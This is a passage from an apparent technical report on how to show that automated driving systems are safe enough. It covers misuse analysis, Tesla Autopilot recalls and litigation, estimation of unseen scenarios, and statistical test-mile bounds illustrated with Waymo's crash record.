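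Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead. It has four steps, which can be applied to the motorway assistant. First, the analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, such as the car approaching an obstacle with nobody in control. Second, they draw a diagram of who controls what. The driver supervises the assistant, the assistant moves the wheel and brakes, and the display and camera carry information back. Third, they ask whether each control action could be dangerous if it is omitted, performed, mistimed, or stopped too soon or too late. A request to take over, for instance, is dangerous if it never comes, if it comes so often that drivers ignore it, if it comes a second before impact, or if it stops before the driver has reacted. Finally, they look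 for what could cause each dangerous action. For example, the driver might cancel the steering by nudging the wheel and not notice, because the cruise control is still holding the speed.

STPA can find cases like that last example, in which every part works. It can also find misuse, because the driver is part of the diagram. But it is complete only relative to the diagram. Ten control actions lead to forty questions, and if the diagram has no passenger, none of those questions will cover a passenger who grabs the wheel.

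Scenario catalogues draw on crash records, test drives and expert suggestions. In 2007, researchers for the US government sorted police-reported crashes into 37 types by what happened just before impact. These types leave open details such as the light, the road surface and the speed of the car ahead. If ten such details can each take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Simulating each for one minute would add up to more than 18 years of simulated driving. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values, but they may miss a crash that happens only when three particular conditions occur together.

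### Deriving a misuse scenario

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, addresses harm from systems that have not broken down. It covers sensors and algorithms that are inadequate for the situation, and foreseeable misuse. Direct misuse can trigger hazardous behaviour by the system, as when a driver overestimates a lane-keeping assistant and switches it on where the lane markings have worn away. Indirect misuse makes the situation harder to control or the accident worse without causing the system's behaviour, as when a tired driver reacts slowly to an error the assistant would have made anyway.

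An annex to the standard gives an example method for deriving misuse scenarios. *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (Patel and Jung, 2025) applies this method to an automated driving system. The analyst first describes what the function is for, who will use it and where. In the paper, the function is automated driving on a two-lane, one-way highway, with a driver who takes over on request.

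The analyst next looks for ways people could misuse the function, using guide words that follow the driver's thinking. For example, "false recognition" could mean that the driver does not realise the car needs help, and "misjudgement" could mean that the driver takes over but steers too much or too little. The analyst then ranks the possible misuses by severity and likelihood, and writes out the important ones as full scenarios.

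In Patel and Jung's scenario, the car is changing from the right lane to the left, in clear daylight and light traffic, when the lane markings run out. The camera cannot locate the edge of the lane. The car starts to drift and asks the driver to take over, but the driver responds late or steers badly, and the car leaves its lane. The last step of the method is to evaluate how likely the scenario is, how severe its consequences would be, and how well any countermeasure works.

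Patel and Jung ran the scenario in a driving simulator with a gaming steering wheel and pedals. A warning came 6.04 seconds into the run and the request to take over at 7.96 seconds. They counted any response slower than 1.77 seconds as delayed. The driver kept control in 22 of the 50 test cases, and the car left its lane in the other 28. A quick response did not always keep the car in its lane. In one case the driver took over after 1.16 seconds, turned the wheel sharply and left the lane 1.28 seconds later. In two others the driver took more than two seconds to respond but stayed in the lane.

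The 56% failure rate applies to one deliberately difficult situation in a simulator, so it does not estimate how often drivers would fail on the road. Patel and Jung also calculated conditional probabilities, but they inverted the fractions, so one "probability" came out at 1.67. They defined an accuracy score for how well a system detects and mitigates misuse, but reported no value for it. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, a companion study of the same scenario by Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025), presents its alarm and display as a demonstration and does not evaluate whether they prevent misuse. Its simulator also could not reproduce the feel of a moving car. An analyst can evidently turn one entry in a list of misuses into a repeatable test. Neither study tested the harder question of whether the method finds the misuses that matter, and both describe brainstorming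 and existing knowledge as sources for the scenarios.

### Known, unknown and out of scope

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For example, driving in light rain might be a known safe scenario, and low sun on worn road markings a known hazardous one. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the main difficulty, because developers cannot redesign the car for a situation they have not thought of. They use analysis and testing to find these scenarios, then change the system or restrict the conditions it operates in until the known hazards are acceptably rare or mild. The standard allows some unknown hazards to remain if there is evidence that the risk from them is acceptably low.

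The standard excludes cyberattacks and "feature abuse", which covers deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. A deliberate act is not always abuse, however. Patel and Jung include deliberate violations as well as errors among the misuses to consider, and knowingly looking at a phone while driving is very predictable. Taping over the camera is harder to classify, and two reasonable engineers could disagree about it. If a maker called it abuse and dropped it from the worked example, the calculated risk would fall by 40%, but the number of crashes would stay the same.

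### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. US authorities have a long record of one kind of Autopilot misuse, beginning with a fatal crash in May 2016. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, closed its first inquiry without identifying a defect trend. By then Tesla had introduced "strikeouts", under which a driver who ignored warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

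NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. Its closing report, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes. About half had too little data, were another driver's fault, or turned out to be irrelevant. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
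| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver cancelled the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

NHTSA found that foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver's attention with controls that encouraged drivers to trust it. The crash analysis in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) supports this conclusion. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and it was at least five seconds in 59 of them and more than ten in 19. The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Autopilot's pre-recall attention checks. When drivers tried to steer by hand, Autopilot resisted and switched off its automatic steering, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and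 then resumed. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control.

These findings do not include a reliable crash rate, because Tesla received data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. NHTSA therefore relied on what happened in each crash and whether an attentive driver could have avoided it. That was enough to find a defect, but not to estimate the probabilities that the formula requires.

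In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, covering every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but stated that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks off the motorway, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

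In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes after the recall and its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how many drivers now watch the road.

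### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped a phone, bent down to find it, and drove through a stop sign at 62 miles per hour into a parked car. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that the judge treated as largely undisputed. Tesla's owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the car allowed the driver, McGee, to use it on the road in this case. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months of ownership, and often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and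 back into drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the last trip, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded this behaviour without significantly restricting his access to the feature.

McGee was also clearly at fault. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45-mile-per-hour limit, and admitted that watching the road was the driver's job. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that the same crash could have happened without Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom still let the case go to trial. She held that careless driving did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, particularly since McGee testified to expecting Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

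In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argues that a pre-trial agreement caps the total at $172 million, but the plaintiffs dispute this (Michigan Public, 2025).

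Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects to any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive award.

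If the verdict stands, Tesla will be held partly responsible even though the driver was also at fault. The argument that McGee might have crashed anyway is serious because it concerns how much risk Autopilot adds, and the parties disagreed about whether Autopilot makes drivers look away more often. It is a weaker answer to the charge that Tesla should have expected the misuse, because McGee already had 23 strikeouts and Tesla no longer had to predict how he would behave.

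The case also shows that listing misuses does little by itself to prevent them. Tesla's manual had warned drivers to pay attention and not to use the feature on unsuitable roads, but the company still let them misuse it in both ways.

### Why the list stays open

Some hazards are never listed. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes highly automated systems as working in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Some conditions are so rare that no one has encountered them. Others arise after the design is finished, because roads, vehicles and habits change.

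Listing every use and misuse is also difficult because other people react to the system. Drivers who learn that an automated car always yields may start cutting in front of it, which would make sudden braking more common than in any earlier traffic record. Rueß and Burton point to roads shared by human drivers and automated vehicles from several makers, all following different norms. No single maker controls the combined behaviour or can test it alone. Users also misunderstand the system itself. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, recommends mapping the ways users can be wrong about the system and its surroundings. Such a map would include a driver who thinks the automated steering is still on, but only if researchers had thought of that mistake or seen it in a trial.

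Even in familiar situations, there is a gap between what people want and what the requirements specify. Habli noted this gap, and Rueß and Burton call it a "semantic gap". Suppose the specification requires a car to stop at red lights, and a police officer waves traffic through one. A car that stays stopped meets the specification but may block an ambulance. The engineers could add a rule about police officers, but they would then need others for roadworkers, for children in police costumes, and for officers whose gestures are meant for someone else, and would eventually be trying to write down ordinary human judgement.

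*What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that an open environment creates the same uncertainty for a car controlled entirely by written rules as for one that uses machine learning. Developers can reduce that uncertainty but never eliminate it. Learned components also have another problem, because their training data may under-represent conditions the developers do know about.

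### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can list the unseen scenarios, but it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. Alan Turing devised the method during wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers drive for $n$ hours and label each hour with one scenario type, such as the most demanding event in that hour. Suppose also that the hours are independent and that each has the same unknown probability $p_i$ of being labelled type $i$.

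The chance that type $i$ fails to appear in all $n$ hours is $(1-p_i)^n$. The chance that it is absent from the test and then turns up in the next hour is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Adding over all types gives the average chance that the next hour brings something new:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

The testers cannot calculate this, because they do not know the probabilities or even how many types exist. They can, however, count $N_1$, the number of types they saw exactly once. A type appears exactly once with probability $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, since any of the $n$ hours could be the one that contains it. The average value of $N_1/n$ is therefore

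$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, as if the test had been an hour shorter. On average $N_1/n$ is slightly too high, by at most $1/n$. After 100,000 hours in which 50 types each appeared once, the Good–Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next hour brings an unseen type})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}=\frac{50}{100{,}000}=0.0005.$$

That is one hour in 2,000, or 500,000 hours a year for a fleet that drives a billion. In the worked example, the listed uses produced 2.53 × 10⁻⁷ serious crashes per hour against a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷. If hours with unseen scenarios are as dangerous as hours with the attention monitor defeated, at one crash per 10,000 hours, they add 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. The total becomes 3.03 × 10⁻⁷, and the assistant fails. The estimate gives only the frequency of unseen scenarios, so the danger in each must be estimated separately.

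The 0.0005 is also a best guess rather than an upper bound. If another 25 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.00066. The estimate depends even more on how testers label what they see. Testers who distinguish a deer from a dog, and a standing deer from a running one, will see more types only once than testers who record every animal on the road as one type, so their estimate will be higher for the same drive. With fine enough labels, every hour is unique and the estimate is 1. The estimate is meaningful only if the types are narrow enough that coping with one example of a type is good evidence of coping with the rest.

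New users break the assumption that the probabilities are fixed. Professional test drivers do not fall asleep at the wheel, so a sleeping driver has a probability of almost zero during the test and does not appear among the types seen once. Suppose that ordinary customers later account for 5% of the hours, and that 1% of their hours bring a scenario missing from the list. This alone adds 0.0005 and almost doubles the estimate. New purposes have the same effect, for example when delivery companies start using the assistant for night shifts. Misuse that adapts to safeguards does too, because the people misusing the system look for cases the testers missed. The hours may also not be independent, since one snowstorm can fill a week with related scenarios.

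### Systems with no stated domain

These methods all assume that someone has described what the system is for. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, explain prescriptions and write control software. Khlaaf argues that, without an operational design domain, such a model has too many applications for its risk to be tractable to evaluate. Testing general properties of the model, such as its average tendency to produce biased text, does not solve this problem, because the same output has different consequences in different settings. A biased sentence in a short story and one in a hiring recommendation harm different people in different ways.

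Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Each assessment would specify the application, the people involved, the ways in which harm could enter or leave the system, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. The proposal's sample lists contain 17 fields of application, 8 roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, which give 2,584 combinations even without distinguishing between tasks. Most of these combinations would not apply to a hospital that wants a model only to summarise discharge letters.

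Restricting a system to a stated domain makes the list manageable but does not complete the proof. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work. Unless the provider enforces a chatbot's stated domain, users can ignore it as easily as drivers can ignore Tesla's restriction to highways. A developer who sells open-ended access also cannot assess every use separately, because customers will invent some uses later.

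The usual reply is that a developer can bound a few severe harms without knowing all the uses. For a particular harm $h$, such as an attack that disables a power grid,

$$\sum_{u\in U}P(u)\,P(h\mid u)\;\le\;\max_{u\in U}P(h\mid u).$$

The average over all uses cannot exceed the worst use. If the model lacks an ability that the attack requires, its contribution is small in every use, including uses nobody has listed, and the developer does not need $P(u)$. The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks depend on this reasoning. Instead of searching endlessly through uses, skilled testers can at least attempt to find the strongest help that anyone could get from the model.

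The reply holds for harms that need a scarce ability, provided testers can elicit that ability as well as future users will. Once a model has the ability, its worst use is harmful, and the developer needs evidence about safeguards and attackers instead. The argument does not apply to harms that need no special ability. In Anterola and colleagues' estimates, most cybercrime losses came from simple, high-volume fraud, which a model can assist by writing ordinary, fluent letters.

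Khlaaf's objection therefore defeats a claim that a general-purpose model's total risk is acceptable, but not narrower claims about specific harms. A developer who relies on these narrower claims has to list harms instead of uses, and any harm missing from the list is also counted as zero risk. For example, a claim about power grids would not cover a patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. To cover that patient, someone has to define the medical use and assess it.

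## How much testing would show that the risk is low enough?

Once a maker has listed the uses of a system, they need an upper bound on the probability of harm from each use. The most direct way to get these bounds is to run the system and count how often it does harm. The statistics are simple, but the tests become very long when the acceptable risk is small.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a car has the same probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of covering $n$ miles without a fatal crash is then $(1-p)^n$. To claim with statistical confidence $C$ that the true probability is below $p$, a tester needs a test so long that a car at $p$ would get through it with probability only $1-C$:

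$$(1-p)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ almost equals $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95% confidence the numerator is 3.0, so the test takes about $3/p$ miles. At 99% it takes about $4.6/p$. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 1.5 times as many miles, while making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

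Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

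Showing by testing that the risk is low enough is difficult because deaths are rare. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider farm and factory vehicles for which one failure in a thousand miles might be tolerable. About 3,000 miles without a failure would be enough for those vehicles.

### A slightly better driver

RAND's formula sets the test length so that a car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of passing. A car that is 20% safer has about a 9% chance, and even one that is ten times safer fails about a quarter of the time.

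A maker whose car is 20% safer therefore has to accept that deaths will happen, and compare the count with what human drivers would have had. The car's true rate is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 0.218 below the human rate. As the miles add up, the expected gap in deaths grows in proportion to them, while chance variation in the count grows only with their square root. The gap reaches 1.645 standard deviations, the usual mark for 95% statistical confidence in one direction, when

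$$0.218\times10^{-8}\,n = 1.645\sqrt{0.872\times10^{-8}\,n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx 5.0\times10^{9}.$$

Over those five billion miles, the cars would have had about 43 deaths and human drivers about 54. The maker would still have only an even chance of passing, since bad luck could push the count above 43. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two death rates, so halving the improvement more than quadruples the miles needed.

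### One failure in a billion hours

For the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, the formula requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need 342 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody could avoid this problem for software. Running two separately written programs and relying on at least one being right would shorten the testing only if the tester could show that they fail independently. If each fails in three hours out of 100,000, a tester can show that in 100,000 hours per program, and if they also fail independently, both fail in the same hour with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. But observing joint failures that rare, to show independence, takes as long as the test the tester was trying to avoid. There is also evidence against independence. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy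 Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, written separately to the same specification, and they failed together far more often than independence predicts. Two networks trained on similar images could easily fail on the same inputs too.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian reasoning. Take an assessor who starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the assessor's probability that the next $s$ hours will also be free of failures is

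$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. Reaching 99% confidence, in the Bayesian sense, would take 99,000 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, such as good development practice and success with earlier products. They thought it could help, but not enough to close a gap of several factors of ten.

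Aviation authorities certify aircraft without enough testing to show that the risk is acceptable, relying on design analysis and prescribed development methods. If the fleet is large enough, its service record could be used to check the risk estimate decades later.

### Starting from a belief

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about the car before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Nobody has enough evidence to set all those probabilities, so some have to be invented. When the data contain few or no failures, the invented probabilities can determine the result.

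Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is at or below an engineering goal $\epsilon$ and certainty that it is not below some tiny floor. Infinitely many distributions fit such a belief. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim, so no hidden assumption can make the result too optimistic.

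Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst distribution has only two points. When the test produces no deaths, the assessor's belief $\theta$ sits at $\epsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining doubt, $1-\theta$, sits just above the claimed limit $p$. A much worse car would soon have a fatal crash and give itself away, whereas a car just over the limit is the hardest to tell from a good one. Bayes' theorem then gives

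$$P(\text{rate}\le p\mid n\text{ miles, no deaths})\;\ge\;\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for the length of the test gives

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\!\big(19(1-\theta)/\theta\big)}{p-\epsilon}.$$

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human death rate and the goal at one hundredth of that rate. With 90% prior confidence that the system meets the goal, the test requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million. The other entries below follow from the same formula.

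| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Goal: 100 times safer than human drivers | Goal: twice as safe | Goal: 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million miles | 137 million | 343 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million | 1.35 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 943 million | 2.36 billion |

An assessor who gives the ambitious goal a 50% chance before testing needs almost exactly the number of test miles that RAND calculated. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no testing, because 95% is the confidence required. The 69 million miles only raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, so most of the final confidence comes from what the assessor believed before testing. No number of miles can support a limit stricter than $\epsilon$ if the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

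The result looks better when risk is measured as expected harm, as in the formula for total risk. Zhao and colleagues use a different worst-case distribution for expected harm and warn that using the wrong one makes the answer too optimistic. With the 90% belief and 69 million miles without a death, the expected death rate is at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a sixteenth of the human rate. Before the first mile, the same belief allows an expected rate as high as 0.1 deaths per mile, because it does not exclude a car that kills someone every mile. Road testing is therefore a very good way to rule out terrible cars, though it is poor at distinguishing a good car from a slightly bad one.

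### After a death

After a single death, the worst case changes to putting the 90% belief at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A car that safe would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts as strongly as possible against the good hypothesis. The maker would then need about 1.6 billion miles, instead of 69 million, to show that the car matches human drivers.

Zhao and colleagues give two examples with stricter limits. After one death, showing that a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ is met takes 3.88 billion miles, whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. After 43 deaths, a limit of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ takes 78.9 billion miles instead of 6.4 billion. They defend the difference on grounds of public safety. But the floor is close to a guess, and raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion.

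They also list much lower classical figures for these two cases, 243 million and 4.97 billion miles. Those figures are for the easier task of showing only that the rate is below the human one, and the first uses an approximation that fails when there are so few deaths. An exact calculation for one death in 243 million miles gives an upper bound of 1.95 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, well above the human rate.

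### Can anyone justify the belief?

The short test depends on 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Engineers cannot get that confidence from a learned perception system alone, because they have no general way to prove its design correct. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) therefore bases this confidence on separate safety channels that use no machine learning. Such a channel might only bring the car to a safe stop, which makes it simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

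But the channel has to be extremely reliable. Suppose the learned part alone would cause a fatal crash once in a million miles. To reach the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, the channel can miss only about one in 9,000 of those situations. This is roughly the threshold for the strictest safety level in IEC 61508 for functions that act on demand. Even a verified channel can fail for reasons outside its logic. It may depend on the same dirty camera as the network, or it may correctly stop the car in front of a lorry that can't stop in time. Retraining the network also changes which errors the channel has to catch.

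Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, with similar verification, that turned out to be free of safety faults. Such a record might exist for simple protection systems in nuclear plants, but it does not exist for self-driving cars, because confirming that even one earlier model met the goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death. A maker could defend a more modest belief, such as 50% confidence that its car is twice as safe as human drivers. But the test for that takes 540 million miles, which is longer than the test the method was meant to shorten.

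### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the largest detailed record of driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have 1,023 such crashes, while Waymo's cars had about 182, or 82% fewer.

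Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires. It counts every crash in which another road user or object touched a moving or stopped Waymo, whoever was at fault, but excludes crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties and the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

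People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and it compares its cars with the average driver, not with a careful and competent one. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody in the car. An empty car has no passengers to hurt, but Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%.

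Researchers outside the company found a similar pattern (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The judgements were subjective, though two of the three researchers had to agree on each. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that this left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than for human drivers. The overall crash rate was 68% lower. Waymos hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often.

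With 182 injury crashes, chance adds little uncertainty to the estimated rate. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.76 injury crashes per million miles, a fifth of the human rate. Any remaining doubt is about whether the comparison is fair, and it would have to be off by a factor of five to reverse the result.

### Injuries and deaths

When a test produces a few events, the tester can calculate an upper bound on their rate. The tester finds the expected number $m$ at which that many events or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, then divides $m$ by the number of miles. For one event, solving $e^{-m}(1+m)=0.05$ gives $m=4.74$.

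| Fatal crashes seen | 95% upper bound | Bound for 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to get the bound down to 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.86 | 711 million |

Zipper reports that Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles or so, and were not directly responsible for either. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a stopped, empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then ran over the rider and drove off (Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025)).

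Waymo does not publish deaths separately, but it reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to three crashes where about 58 were expected. So at most three crashes were fatal by June 2026, not counting any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) covers a death in Dallas in August 2026, which is outside both the period and the five areas these figures cover.

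With two fatal crashes, the upper bound is more than twice the human rate. Other drivers caused both crashes, but excluding them would be unfair to human drivers, whose statistics include crashes that somebody else caused. Even a count of zero would only lower the bound to 1.10, just above RAND's benchmark.

The same figures cannot show that Waymo is worse. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided 127 million miles by two and got a higher death rate than the American average of one per 80 million miles. But two events in 127 million miles are compatible with a rate of about 0.3 to 5 per 100 million miles, using a 95% bound on each side, and that range includes the American average. The comparison also makes Waymo look worse than it is, because Waymo's count is of vehicles involved, while the national rate counts deaths. A collision between two cars that kills one person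 counts once in the national rate but involves two vehicles.

Fewer injuries may imply fewer deaths, since Waymo's cars do not drive drunk or speed, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. But this inference assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for robotaxis as for human drivers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that the ratio might be higher for robotaxis because their passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts. Of the three serious crashes in Waymo's figures, two were apparently the fatal ones. These are too few crashes to establish that the ratio is different for robotaxis, but they give little reason to assume it is the same.

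Both Waymo and its critics accept that its cars have driven too few miles to support a conclusion about deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles. Waymo added about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need more than eight years to reach that total. A large improvement over human drivers would show up sooner. If Waymo's true death rate is a fifth of the human rate, there should be about two deaths in a billion miles, which would put the upper bound on its death rate at 0.63 per 100 million miles.

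### What the miles have to represent

All these bounds assume a constant rate. Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, partly because each version alone would have too little data. The average could then stay steady even if a recent version were worse, and Koopman wants companies to restart their count after major updates.

The bounds also assume that failures on different miles are independent, which may not hold for a fleet whose cars all run the same software. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, with an estimated defect rate of 100%. Millions of miles on dry roads had not revealed the fault,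 and heavy rain could expose every car in a city to it on the same evening.

When failures are clustered, a long series of tests without a failure can be almost worthless as evidence of low risk. If tests were independent, 3,000 tests without a failure would support a limit of one failure in a thousand tests with 95% statistical confidence. But suppose a system fails at exactly that rate on average, and its failures come in runs of about a hundred. A new run then begins in only about one test out of 100,000, so the system would pass all 3,000 tests about 97% of the time, compared with 5% if its failures were independent.

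*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who suspect that failures cluster. If the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a long run of successes eventually lowers that confidence, because such a run is also likely if failures are rare but come in long runs. In some cases, a test with a few isolated failures gives more confidence than one with none, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Salako and Zhao also find cases in which assuming independence does no harm, so the assumption is worth checking rather than rejecting outright.

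The last assumption is that the test matches the operational profile, meaning how often each situation and use occurs in service. Waymo's published comparison supports a claim only about the driving it covers, which was on surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow and, as Liu points out, mostly at 35 miles per hour or less. A maker that has tested two kinds of road separately can recalculate the total risk for a new mix of the two, but not for a mix that includes snowy freeways if its cars have never driven on them.

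### Making rare events common

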